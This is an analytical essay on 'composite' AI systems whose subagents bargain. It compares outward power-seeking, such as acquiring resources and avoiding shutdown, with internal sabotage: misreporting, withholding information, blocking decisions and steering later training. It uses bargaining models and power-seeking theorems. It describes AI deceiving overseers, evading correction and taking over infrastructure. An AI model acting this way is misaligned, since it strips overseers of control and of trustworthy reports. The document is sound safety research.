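# Whether outward expansion or internal sabotage makes a composite AI more dangerous

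## What is a composite AI, and what are the two ways its parts can compete?

A composite AI is an AI system whose behaviour results from several of its parts competing and cooperating. Each part is a subagent, meaning that an observer can usefully describe it as having goals of its own. People have long described companies and minds this way. A company signs contracts as one body while its departments fight over the budget, and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, argued in the 1980s that a human mind is a society of simpler agents. Some researchers in AI safety, which studies how AI systems might cause serious harm, now apply the same description to advanced AI.

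If this description fits an AI, its subagents can compete over what the whole AI does. A subagent can seek more say through outward expansion, which means acquiring resources, access or influence outside the composite AI, or through internal sabotage, which means weakening, misinforming or blocking the other subagents. Both cause trouble for the overseers, the people and institutions that test, monitor, retrain or shut down the AI, but it isn't obvious which causes more.

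A part of a system counts as a subagent only if it can usefully be described as an agent. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a thing's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. The stance helps with an ant colony but not much with a crowd in a shopping mall. Kulveit is interested in systems where it helps with both the whole and its parts. He suggests that training might leave an AI with various "smaller AIs" inside it, such as one tracking helpfulness to the user and another tracking harmlessness, and that the whole would then change as these interact. He also thinks nobody yet has a good mathematical formalism for such systems.

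A latent subagent sits inside a single trained network. It might be a persona that the model can adopt, or a cluster of consistent beliefs and goals. The stricter the standard of consistency, the smaller and more numerous the subagents; under a loose standard, there are only a few, each the size of an ideology. An explicit subagent is a separately running model, or a separately running copy of one, within a larger system. Overseers can at least count subagents of this sort. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability for AI agents, gives an example with two copies of Anthropic's model Claude. One has a private goal of diverting the user to Copenhagen, which it might drop in a deal with the other copy, Istanbul-Claude, for the sake of aims they share. As Istanbul-Claude grows more confident that they share these aims, it can give its partner more permissions.

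### Goals that bargain

The fullest account of why such parts would compete comes from Richard Ngo, an independent researcher who used to work at OpenAI. His *Coalitional agency* (2024) starts from a tension in any agent that learns. The agent has reason to protect its current goals, since it will stop working towards them if they change (an instance of instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means). But learning also changes the concepts in which the agent framed those goals. Ngo's example is a medieval believer whose highest aim is to get their soul into heaven, and who later becomes clever enough to realise that souls and heaven don't exist. The believer can drop the aim, replace it with a related one such as avoiding torture in this life, or keep it and reason ever more awkwardly as if souls and heaven existed. Ngo suggests that the goals themselves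 settle such questions by bargaining. He bases this on three assumptions and has doubts about each.

Ngo assumes that one can treat goals as subagents that pursue their own interests "in a situationally-aware way". A situationally aware subagent models itself as one part of a larger system, in which other parts want other things and training could strengthen or erase it. This matters because a bundle of habits that doesn't model its rivals might crowd them out by accident but could hardly plan to. In 2024, Ngo conceded that people still disputed whether whole AIs had this kind of awareness, and that ascribing it to their parts was even more speculative. He finds it plausible for subagents as big as a worldview, but less plausible the smaller the subagent. He keeps the assumption mainly because he finds it hard to describe inner conflict in humans without it.

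A further assumption is that the agent has a higher-level goal of making its goals more systematic, and that bargaining between this goal and the particular ones shapes how the particular ones develop. An obvious objection is that a neural network doesn't control how gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts its weights during training, changes it. Ngo replies that, in the long term, an AI might select or write its own training data, steer its updates through its choice of what to explore or how to think, or persuade people to change the training.

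Ngo's remaining assumption is that external incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, but do affect each goal's bargaining power and how easily the goals can make binding agreements. Nobody enforces these agreements, and a later, smarter version of the agent will face heavy pressure to break commitments that an earlier version made in ignorance. Ngo thinks some reasoning from symmetry might help, since an agent that breaks its past self's promises can hardly expect its future self to keep the ones it makes now. He treats this as a research question, though, and calls the whole frame speculative and vague.

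If something like it is right, a fairly stupid subagent can keep real influence over a much cleverer whole because it secured that influence early. Overseers also influence the bargaining, even where the AI can get around their controls. Ngo suggests that a subagent aligned with humans could gain influence because it could easily warn them about the other subagents, whether or not it ever did.

A commenter on *Towards Sub-agent Dynamics and Conflict*, written by another researcher under Ngo's mentorship, gives a human example of this competition, in which someone wakes up hung-over after a party. The wish to be productive has good reason to cripple the wish to drink, for instance through a vow never to do it again, while the wish to drink is too short-sighted to defend itself. In theory the long-sighted motive should win, but many people keep partying for years, which the commenter attributes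 partly to social cues and advertising that reinforce the wish to drink. One motive attacks its rival, and the rival survives on outside support that it did not recruit.

### A worked bargain

Bargaining theory makes it possible to compare the two routes numerically. A subagent's fallback, or disagreement point, is what it gets if bargaining fails. Leverage is anything that improves a subagent's share when the subagents bargain over what the whole does. A good fallback is leverage because a subagent that has one needs the deal less.

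John Nash proposed the standard solution in 1950. Among all the deals open to the parties, it selects the one that maximises the product of their gains over their fallbacks. When two parties divide a fixed quantity and each values every unit equally, each gets its fallback plus half the surplus, which is the total minus both fallbacks. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, derives the same even split from a game in which each side chooses how tough to be and greater toughness always raises the risk that the talks collapse.

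Suppose subagents A and B have to divide 10 units of influence over a system, perhaps hours of computing time for the projects each prefers. Each would get 3 if they failed to agree. The surplus from agreeing is 10 − 3 − 3 = 4, which they split equally, so each gets 3 + 2 = 5. The table below shows this starting point and three actions A might take in response.

| Case | A's fallback | B's fallback | Total | Surplus | A gets | B gets |
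|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| A acquires outside resources | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| A cuts B's fallback | 3 | 1 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| A cuts B's fallback and destroys 1 unit | 3 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Outward expansion and clean sabotage are worth exactly the same to A. If the total is T and the fallbacks are a and b, A's share is (T + a − b) / 2, so adding a unit to A's own fallback raises A's share by as much as taking a unit from B's.

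The formula also gives the point at which sabotage stops benefiting A. Cutting B's fallback by 2 units raises A's share by 1 unit, and each unit destroyed in the process lowers it by half a unit. A therefore gains as long as the sabotage destroys less than 2 units, a fifth of the total to be divided. Any destruction leaves the two subagents worse off together, but below that limit A still has a reason to cause it.

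The two routes are no longer equivalent if the outside resources are useful to the whole system. Suppose A's expansion raises its fallback to 5 and also adds 2 units to the total. A then gets 7 and B still gets 5. B has no reason to object, and if the expansion adds more than 2 units, B has a reason to help. The loss falls on whoever held those resources before, and they have no part in the bargaining. Sabotage can't win B's support this way because it doesn't increase the total.

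The example simplifies by giving both subagents the same attitude to risk and knowledge of each other's fallbacks. In Rasmusen's model, the more risk-averse party ends up with the smaller share. And if B didn't know A's fallback, A would have the easier option of claiming a fallback of 5, and would collect 6 if B believed it. The distinction between outward expansion and internal sabotage is also only about means, and doesn't determine whose fallback changes. Ngo's human-aligned subagent has a connection to people outside the AI, but the connection is valuable because of what it would do to the other subagents if they refused to deal.

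Researchers have only begun to study AI agents that bargain for themselves. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) develops contracts, ranging from formal to plain-language, for agents that run on large language models, and notes that bargaining can take account of outside options, which are similar to fallbacks. It also describes such agents' use of contracts that they negotiate and execute themselves as largely unexplored. The table therefore shows what would be advantageous in theory, not what AI systems have been observed to do.

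### Would rational parts merge?

In the last row of the table, one unit is wasted. Rational parties should foresee this and agree on something better. If they agree on everything, they no longer fight, and the composite AI has become a single agent.

In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth argued that a committee whose members must all approve any change can be as hard to exploit as a single agent, even though no single ranking of outcomes describes its choices. He considered such committees a natural model for many systems, including humans. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell withdrew much of this argument because it had overlooked contracts.

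In one example, John and David share a pizza, strangers offer to swap it for others, and either of them can veto a swap. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. If they hold mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes; if they hold anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes. They therefore can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, although both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract in which John gives up his veto with some probability and David gives up his with some other probability. They choose these probabilities so that their chance of ending up with anchovy stays the same, while their chance of pepperoni rises and their chance of mushroom falls, which benefits both.

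Wentworth and Lorell argue more generally that as long as the group's preferences have a gap of this kind, its members can benefit from another contract. The process stops only when the group behaves like a single agent with a single ranking. They therefore expect competition among rational subagents to end in full coherence, where coherence is the degree to which the whole system's actions serve one consistent set of goals.

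Critics of Ngo's more recent work have made the point more abstractly. A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other deal would make one party better off without making another worse off. Two AIs that are about to merge would be foolish to accept anything less. Under standard conditions, the efficient deals are the ones a single agent would pick if it maximised some weighted sum of the two parties' interests. The AIs would have to bargain over the weights, but they are supposed to agree that the deal should be efficient.

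Ngo replies that such mergers reward lying and reneging. Calculating the weighted sum requires knowing each party's true interests, and usually the only way to learn them is to ask, so each party does better by misreporting. A party that discovers it will get nothing more from the arrangement also has a strong incentive to leave. Finally, the efficient arrangement tends to put one party in charge of looking after the other, which the other would be unwise to accept. Ngo therefore expects each party to keep some power and accept the resulting inefficiency, much as democracies accept the inefficiency of political competition.

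One of the critics suggested a remedy in which the two AIs jointly build a successor, watch each other while they do it, and then hand everything over to it. Ngo thinks this solves the problem only where the code states the system's goals outright. With a neural network that nobody can interpret, each side would still have to take the other's word. Whether subagents would merge therefore seems to depend heavily on whether they could check each other's goals, so better tools for reading networks would make merger more likely if an AI could use them on itself.

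Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge weak points in their own argument. Bargaining might break down. If the subagents disagree about which offers are coming, there may be no contract that both would accept, although bets or insurance might solve this. A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* rejects the conclusion, objecting that the argument considers only one rule for deciding with incomplete preferences, a short-sighted veto. If another rule already avoids the losses, the subagents gain nothing from the contract.

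The merger argument seems sound as a claim about where idealised subagents would end up, but it gives little indication of how long they would take to get there. An AI's subagents could remain only partly merged for as long as it is in use. Even if they did merge fully, overseers shouldn't rely on this to protect them, because merger would end the sabotage but also remove any internal opposition.

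### Do current AI systems contain subagents?

A more basic doubt is whether an AI needs to have agent-like parts at all, since it can be competent without them. A simple chess engine searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with a fixed formula, and it has no parts that bargain with each other. One critic of Kulveit's programme wrote that the view of a single human mind as several agents is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. He expects the components of future AI to differ in abilities and tendencies without being much like agents.

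Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, come closest to a formal theory. They represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, where a higher probability means that the agent favours the outcome more. To form a composite they raise each member's distribution to a power that stands for its weight, multiply the results together, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one:

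P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Each member scores an outcome by the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, and it benefits if its expected score is higher under the composite's distribution than under its own. With only two possible outcomes, a composite of two members whose probabilities differ can't benefit one without leaving the other worse off. With three or more outcomes, every member can gain. Suppose one member puts 70% on a compromise, 29.9% on its own favored outcome and 0.1% on the other member's, and the other member does the same with the two favored outcomes swapped. If they are weighted equally, the composite puts about 95% on the compromise, and each member does better than it would alone.

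Lee and colleagues also prove that some sets of agents are incompatible, meaning that under any choice of weights, at least one member is worse off for belonging. Such a member roughly corresponds to a subagent with a standing reason to fight.

But the same mathematics lets anyone factor any agent into any number of distinct subagents. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and state that the components need not correspond to any circuit or persona that a researcher could identify in a trained model. Because such a decomposition always exists, it can't be evidence that a particular network has rival parts.

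More direct evidence is limited. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) cites recent findings that advanced models internally simulate interactions among several agents, like "societies of thought", and reason more accurately as a result. This is a kind of plurality inside the models, but it doesn't establish that they contain subagents of the kind Ngo describes. A model could simulate an argument between two voices to get a sum right without either voice having a goal that outlasts the answer.

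Most of this doubt doesn't apply to explicit subagents, because they run as separate copies that anyone can identify. It is still uncertain how far their goals diverge, since the copies often share the same weights and differ only in their instructions.

### What "more dangerous" means

Danger here means danger to the overseers and the people who depend on them. Harm to a losing subagent doesn't count. The comparison uses three criteria: how much harm the system can do, how likely overseers are to notice the problem before the harm happens or becomes irreversible, and how likely they are to be able to fix it.

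Let H be the harm the system would do if nobody stopped it, p the chance that overseers notice in time, and q the chance that they can fix the problem once they have noticed it. The expected harm is then roughly H × (1 − p × q).

The three quantities aren't independent, so the comparison is harder than the formula suggests. A system that can do more harm can often also do more to avoid notice or resist repair, so p and q tend to be lower when H is high. Harm that arrives quickly also leaves less time in which noticing it can help. And q depends on what the overseers have noticed. If they see that a system's work has got worse but don't know which subagent is responsible, they could easily retrain the wrong one.

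The dependence can also go in the opposite direction. Damage inside a system may make it less capable and obscure the signs that overseers rely on, so that H and p fall together. With invented numbers, a system that could do 100 units of harm, with p at 0.9 and q at 0.8, has an expected harm of 28. A weaker system that could do only 60 units, with the same q but p at 0.4, has an expected harm of about 41.

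## Why would outward expansion look like a single power-seeking agent?

A composite AI could behave much like the usual picture of a dangerous AI, a single agent that plans to gain power, even if none of its subagents valued power for its own sake. If resources such as money, computing time and access to other systems help with most goals, a subagent will usually have some use for more of them. Subagents with different goals can therefore agree to acquire resources while still disagreeing about what to use them for. If they act on that agreement, the whole AI gains power, and to an outside observer it appears to have a single ambition.

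Company departments that fight over the budget will routinely all support a plan that doubles it. In the bargaining example, expansion could likewise win B's support, but sabotage couldn't. Rival subagents can therefore probably agree on expansion more easily than on anything else, although this depends on how widely useful resources are and whether the agreement can hold.

### Why different goals call for the same means

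Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 gave the best-known statements of instrumental convergence. They and others have suggested that agents with very different final goals would all have reason to keep operating, protect their current goals, gather resources and information, improve their own thinking and preserve their options. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats most of these as forms of power, because each helps an agent get whatever it wants.

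A small example shows why an AI's final goal might not matter much. Suppose an AI has to choose between an action that leads only to outcome W and an action that lets it choose later among X, Y and Z. An observer who knows nothing about its goal can treat all 24 possible rankings of the four outcomes as equally likely. W ranks first in 6 of them. In the other 18, the AI's favourite is X, Y or Z, so it does better to keep those three open. An AI with a randomly drawn goal therefore does better with the second action three times in four, even if it doesn't value open options in themselves.

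Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this sort of counting into a theorem. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves step by step through a finite set of states and collects a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as roughly how well an agent could do from there onwards, averaged over many reward functions it might have:

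POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total reward the agent can get starting from s, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent can't change the fact that it is already there. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, and a state with a free choice among three lasting outcomes has a power of 3/4 when γ is close to 1.

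The theorem applies when the options after one action contain a copy of the options after another, meaning that relabelling some states would turn the smaller set into part of the larger. Any reward function can be rearranged by changing which states get which rewards. Under some further conditions on which states the agent can reach, at least as many of the possible rearrangements favour the larger set as favour the smaller. Shutdown leaves an extremely small set of options, since an agent that has entered it can't go anywhere else. Turner and colleagues conclude that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown.

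It is only a conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at other agents' expense. More power also isn't always better. In one small environment, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, but going to the more powerful state is better for only a third of randomly drawn reward functions. Gaining power can take an agent away from what it values, so subagents that care about different things may not agree that it's worthwhile.

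### Does the theorem cover a system that bargains or votes?

This theorem concerns an agent with one reward function and a perfect strategy for it, but a composite AI may have neither. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces the requirement of a perfect strategy with the requirement that a decision rule be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its settings can redirect it from one outcome to another.

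The paper's example is the video game Pac-Man, where one direction leads to death by a ghost and the other to a cherry or an apple. Suppose some setting makes the rule choose death. Swapping the values of death and the cherry makes it choose the cherry, and swapping those of death and the apple makes it choose the apple. For every setting that favours death, there are two that favour staying alive, so at least two thirds of the rearrangements favour survival or are indifferent. With n outcomes in one direction and one in the other, the minimum share is n / (n + 1), which is again three in four when n is 3.

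This applies to a wide range of decision rules, including those of agents that maximise expected utility, minimise it, pick better outcomes with higher probability, or pick at random among outcomes that are good enough. It doesn't apply to a rule that makes the same choice whatever its settings. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. The older algorithm DQN never learns to leave the first room of the game Montezuma's Revenge, so no change in its rewards could send it elsewhere, while algorithms that explore better can learn to go where the rewards are.

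All the rules on this list take a single utility function. A composite AI has one if its subagents have merged and the whole maximises a weighted sum of their interests, so the result applies to it directly. Turner and Tadepalli also prove a more general lemma, which seems to cover many systems that haven't merged. Its settings can be anything that can be rearranged, which could include a list of utility functions, one for each subagent. The main requirement is that if every subagent's values for two outcomes swap, the group's tendency to choose those outcomes swaps too. Voting theorists call this property neutrality. Plurality voting has it if a coin breaks ties, and so does Nash's bargaining solution if the fallbacks stay fixed. For such systems, at least three quarters of the rearrangements favour the larger set in the example or leave the group indifferent.

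Vetoes are different because they favor the status quo. Suppose that W is what happens if the subagents do nothing, that their goals are independent, and that each has a three-in-four chance of preferring to keep X, Y and Z open. If all of them must agree, two subagents will choose expansion 56% of the time, three 42%, and five only 24%. If a majority is enough, three subagents will choose it 84% of the time and five 90%. Majority voting therefore makes expansion more likely than it would be with a single subagent, and vetoes make it less likely.

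Subagents that developed in the same network probably have overlapping goals, so they should all agree more often than these figures indicate. Vetoes also protect expansion that happens by default, such as when a system renews its own access to outside servers unless something stops it.

### What survives the objections

Critics mostly accept that power is useful but doubt the conclusions drawn from this. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims: that certain means would help with a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents will pursue those means, and that agents will pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third, which is much stronger than the others, supports the fear of catastrophe. Thorstad notes that he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with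 it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which can seek power without destroying all their competitors.

In a composite AI, such scruples might belong to only one of several subagents, and whether they prevent the robbery would depend on how the subagents make decisions. A subagent with a veto can refuse. Under majority rule the others can overrule it, and in a bargain they can offer it something for its consent. Thorstad's own scruples are harder to get around because he would have to rob the bank himself.

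Thorstad also doubts that advanced AIs would have goals as bad as the argument requires. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The system's answer is weak evidence of how it will act, though, because it can call a plan wrong and still carry it out when it has the means. In a composite AI, the subagent that answers may also not be the one that would gain from expanding.

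His objections to the theorem itself are more technical. One is that the theorem concerns shutdown, and an agent can avoid shutdown without disempowering anybody. Another is that the theorem counts rearrangements of an agent's values, while the agent acts on the values it has. In his example, an agent values shutdown at 3 and no other state above 2. Many rearrangements of these numbers would make it avoid shutdown, but with its actual values it will shut itself down.

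Thorstad also imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. It would follow that developers could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland, which is hard to believe. A sophisticated agent might instead see all those states as much the same, but then we can learn little about what agents will do by counting states.

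This seems to weaken the three-in-four example. If X, Y and Z differ only in which sheep the AI counts, they are effectively one outcome, and the odds fall to one in two. The premise about resources is less vulnerable, because money and computing time can bring about outcomes that differ in ways that matter for many goals.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even randomly selected desires would bias a rational agent, but partly in other directions. The agent would tend to make choices that leave less to chance and that preserve its desires. The bias against chance could count against a risky bid for power. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds some tendency to preserve options, but argues that disempowering humans might close options off, for instance by leaving fewer others for the agent to interact with. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen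 Semler and others, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't even require an agent to preserve its goals. That would undermine Ngo's starting point, that an agent has reason to protect its goals, more than it would undermine the argument about resources.

Tarsney offers a partial defence. He replaces the sequence of rewards with decision trees that end in final outcomes, and draws the agent's utility function at random without favouring any outcome. He concludes that power is a convergent instrumental goal in this setting. But he also proves that no such goal, including power, can rank every pair of options, so an observer who doesn't know the agent's final goals often can't predict its choice. Predictions improve when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

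The gaps in this ranking should matter more to a coalition than to a single agent. If neither computing time nor legal rights clearly gives more power, a single agent can choose based on its own goals. Subagents with different goals may choose differently, so they may agree to expand but disagree about particular cases. Sharadin notes in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what promoting a goal means. Such an account is harder to give for a composite AI, because resources that help one subagent can hurt another that gets none of them.

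Even given these objections, subagents will often have a shared reason to acquire some resources, because resources are useful for many goals. How much they acquire, and at whose expense, depends on what they want and how they decide, unless they can attain near-absolute power.

### Does a coalition meet Carlsmith's conditions?

In an essay from his series on solving the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out conditions an AI must meet before the dangerous kind of power-seeking becomes a concern. Some of these conditions are about agency. The AI must be able to form plans, compare them and carry them out, and planning must drive its behaviour in the case at hand. A language model, for example, might be able to plan without its output coming from any plan. The AI must also be coherent enough to carry out its chosen plan rather than abandon or undermine it for other priorities.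 Finally, the plans it considers must include ways of gaining power that its developers didn't intend.

Other conditions concern motivation. The AI must be motivated at least partly to cause outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for it to gain power and use it. An AI that has to finish a coding task in ten minutes might find extra computing power helpful but have no time to get it by hacking.

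The remaining conditions concern incentives, which Carlsmith illustrates with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live on the run. The money would be useful to her, but her decision also depends on how happy she is in her job, how much she wants the money under those circumstances, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

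Carlsmith expects developers to build AIs that meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, because useful autonomous workers need most of the same properties. He is much less sure about the incentives. He also says his analysis applies to an agent made of modular parts, if one considers the agent as a whole.

The planning condition is the crucial one for a coalition that agrees only on expansion. Such a coalition can meet it while it is acquiring resources, because the subagents can plan to rent more servers or obtain wider permissions without agreeing on their eventual use. But the subagents must not interfere with the plan while it is carried out, and they may have reasons to, because whoever holds the resources could keep them if the coalition broke down. In the bargaining example, A received the whole gain from such an expansion. B would therefore want shared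 control of the servers from the start, and might delay the plan until it got this.

Subagents could also conflict over time horizons, since one with a short horizon wants to spend resources early, while one with a long horizon would prefer to reinvest them. If either can redirect the whole AI whenever it is active, a plan might not last long enough to succeed. Explicit subagents could reduce this problem by assigning the plan to one copy and having the others check its work. For latent subagents that share a single stream of output, the plan would have to survive every change in which subagent is dominant.

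A coalition's incentives also depend on how it makes decisions, since its members may differ in how much they want power and how much they fear failure. If overseers catch the AI and retrain it, some subagents will lose more than others. A subagent that already expects the next round of training to erase it has little to lose from a failed attempt to gain power. If the coalition requires unanimity, it will take only the risks that its most cautious subagent accepts, but under majority rule, reckless subagents with enough allies can outvote the cautious ones.

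### What happens when the subagents spend their gains?

Suppose again that the subagents' goals are independent and random, and that each subagent supports expansion if it prefers any of the three newly available outcomes to W, regardless of whether the others would ever agree to that outcome. The table below shows how often all the subagents support expansion, and how often there is at least one outcome that they all prefer to W.

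| Subagents | Outcomes that expansion keeps open | All support expansion | Some outcome is better than W for all | Share of agreed expansions with no such outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 56% | 48% | 15% |
| 3 | 3 | 42% | 28% | 34% |
| 5 | 3 | 24% | 8% | 65% |
| 3 | 99 | 97% | 86% | 12% |

When three subagents all support an expansion, about a third of the time no use of the gains would leave them all better off than if they had never expanded. With five subagents, this happens about two thirds of the time. A coalition can therefore look like a single agent while it gathers resources and stop looking like one when it has to use them.

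In the last row, expansion opens up far more possibilities. Three subagents then nearly always support it, and deadlock is much rarer. This fits Tarsney's conclusion about near-absolute power. Carlsmith reaches the related conclusion that even a weak interest in power might be enough to motivate a takeover by an AI that could take over the world very easily and by many routes. Such an AI would have little reason to fear failure and could probably find a route that avoided whatever it disliked doing.

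The table probably overstates the deadlock in practice. Subagents can divide money or computing time, whereas in the example they must choose one outcome for everybody. They could also draw lots between outcomes, or agree before expanding on how to share the proceeds, as in Wentworth and Lorell's contracts. A coalition with an enforceable contract of this kind would meet Carlsmith's coherence condition throughout. Without one, foresighted subagents might refuse to expand, while less foresighted ones might expand first and fight afterwards, or keep expanding to put off the fight.

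The prospect of a fight among the subagents should give overseers little comfort. Tarsney lists several reasons why a very capable AI's pursuit of power might be catastrophic. The AI's final goals might be terrible for humans, the loss of human control might be a catastrophe in itself, and the AI might do terrible things on the way to power. Only the danger from final goals depends on what happens once the AI has power. If a coalition of subagents took control of a power grid, for example, the people who depend on it would lose control of it even if the subagents never agreed on what to do with it.

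## What does internal sabotage do to an AI's behaviour?

If a subagent can't get its rivals to support an expansion, or expects them to take the proceeds, it can still gain by making them worse off, as A did in the bargaining example. A subagent could do this by misreporting what it wants or expects, withholding information, blocking decisions, degrading its rivals' work, or influencing later training.

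Some forms of internal sabotage would probably make an AI behave erratically, but others would make it fail in the same way every time or do less.

### Why would parts of an AI work against each other?

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the problem of subsystem alignment, which is how to build an agent whose subsystems don't work against each other or the agent's builders. In its example, an agent has an epistemic subsystem, which aims only for accurate beliefs, and an instrumental subsystem, which uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. If the instrumental subsystem becomes much more capable than the epistemic one, it may try to fool it, because creating the belief that things are going well can be easier than making them go well. Demski and Garrabrant concede that treating the two subsystems as separate agents isn't particularly realistic, but they think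 it is hard to stop subsystems from working at cross purposes, especially if nobody built them on purpose.

Conflict can start when an agent splits up a task. An agent that builds houses might create a subagent whose only goal is to build stairs, and which would sacrifice a bedroom for another staircase. The agent could prevent this by giving the subagent the whole goal of building a good house, but the subagent would then be a second house builder, and nothing would have been simplified. The agent therefore has to give the subagent a simpler stand-in for the goal. The subagent may then find that it can satisfy the stand-in by convincing the rest of the system that it is doing its job.

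Search is another source of conflict. Developers who don't know how to solve a problem can search through a huge number of possible programs for one that solves it, as they do when they train a neural network. The program they find may itself pursue a goal. That goal only has to match the developers' goal on the examples they checked. Demski and Garrabrant think people might be able to align the subsystems they design themselves, but they don't expect anyone to be able to design every subsystem explicitly.

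They also warn against designs that work only while the subsystems are about equally powerful. Generative adversarial networks, in which two neural networks train against each other, can fail this way, because if one network gets too strong, the other no longer gets a useful training signal. A composite AI might have the same weakness. Its subagents could be able to check each other's claims at one level of capability, but lose that ability when a round of training improves one of them too much.

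### Misreporting and withholding information

A subagent can damage the composite AI by misreporting even if it fools nobody. Economists study this with models of cheap talk, meaning claims that the speaker can make without penalty and the listener can't verify. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published the standard model in 1982.

Suppose one subagent knows how many units of computing time a project needs, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely, and the other subagents decide how many to allot. If the informed subagent always wants 10 units more than the project needs, the others can't trust an exact figure, because it would add 10 to any figure they believed. The most it can credibly tell them is whether the project needs more or less than 30 units. The others then allot 15 units in the low case and 65 in the high case. When the project needs exactly 30, the informed subagent would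 like 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by lying about which case applies.

The group's typical error (the root of the average squared error) is then about 18 units, compared with zero if the informed subagent had reported honestly. If that subagent wants at least 25 units more than the project needs, the others can't believe anything it tells them, and the error rises to about 29 units.

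Withholding information can also give a subagent leverage. In *Strategic control and strategic communication*, Alonso (2009) studies a principal who makes decisions and an agent who has the relevant information but different preferences. He finds that the principal may be willing "to trade control for information". A subagent that knows something the others need could similarly demand a say over some decisions in return for sharing it. The composite AI might make better decisions this way than it would without the information. But the subagent with the scarcest knowledge would then gain influence whatever its aims, so every subagent would have a reason to keep what it knows from the others.

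This is easiest to imagine with explicit subagents, since it isn't clear how much latent subagents in the same network could hide from each other.

### Blocking decisions and degrading a rival's work

A subagent with a veto can block decisions it dislikes, but it can also block decisions it doesn't care about to gain leverage. If subagent A badly wants to upgrade a server, subagent B can refuse until A concedes something else. When the threat works, the upgrade goes ahead and an observer sees nothing odd. When it fails, the AI doesn't upgrade the server, and this may happen every time the upgrade is considered.

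Edward Lazear's *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989) gives the standard economic account of degrading a rival's work. Companies often reward workers by rank, for instance by promoting the best performer. A worker can then get ahead by working harder or by making a colleague perform worse, so a bigger prize encourages both.

A simplified version of the model shows how much harm this can do. Two workers each choose an amount of effort e, which lowers their payoff by e²/2, and an amount of sabotage s, which lowers it by 3s²/2, three times as much as the same amount of effort. Each worker's output is their own effort minus the other's sabotage, plus luck. Let m be the value of the prize multiplied by how much one extra unit of lead raises the chance of winning it. A unit of effort and a unit of sabotage each add one unit to a worker's lead, so each worker chooses e = m and s = m/3. Their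 sabotage cancels out, and both are as likely to win as if neither had sabotaged the other.

The surplus per worker, which is output minus the costs of effort and sabotage, is:

(m − m/3) − m²/2 − m²/6 = (2/3) × (m − m²)

If sabotage were impossible, the surplus would be m − m²/2, and the company would do best with a prize that makes m equal to 1, for a surplus of 1/2. With sabotage, that prize leaves no surplus. The company then does best by halving the prize, which gives a surplus of only 1/6. In Lazear's model, a company can therefore do better by paying workers more equally than their performance would suggest.

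*Sabotage in Tournaments* reports a laboratory test of this kind of competition, in which participants worked harder and sabotaged each other more when the gap between the prizes was larger. They sabotaged each other less when the experiment called it "sabotage". Communication also helped when the participants and the person setting the prizes agreed on a smaller gap. The label may have worked because of human scruples that subagents lack, but the prize gap should matter to any subagents that respond to incentives.

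The prize for subagents is influence. A developer who runs several copies of a model on the same project and lets the most successful copy direct the next stage has set up a tournament like Lazear's. If the copies have different goals and can affect each other's work, the developer may get both more effort and more sabotage.

### Influencing later training

Training strengthens whatever behaviour led to good scores. A subagent could therefore gain if it were in control when the system did well and its rival were in control when the system did badly. It wouldn't need access to the network's weights, because an AI might steer its own training through what it explores or how it thinks, as Ngo suggested.

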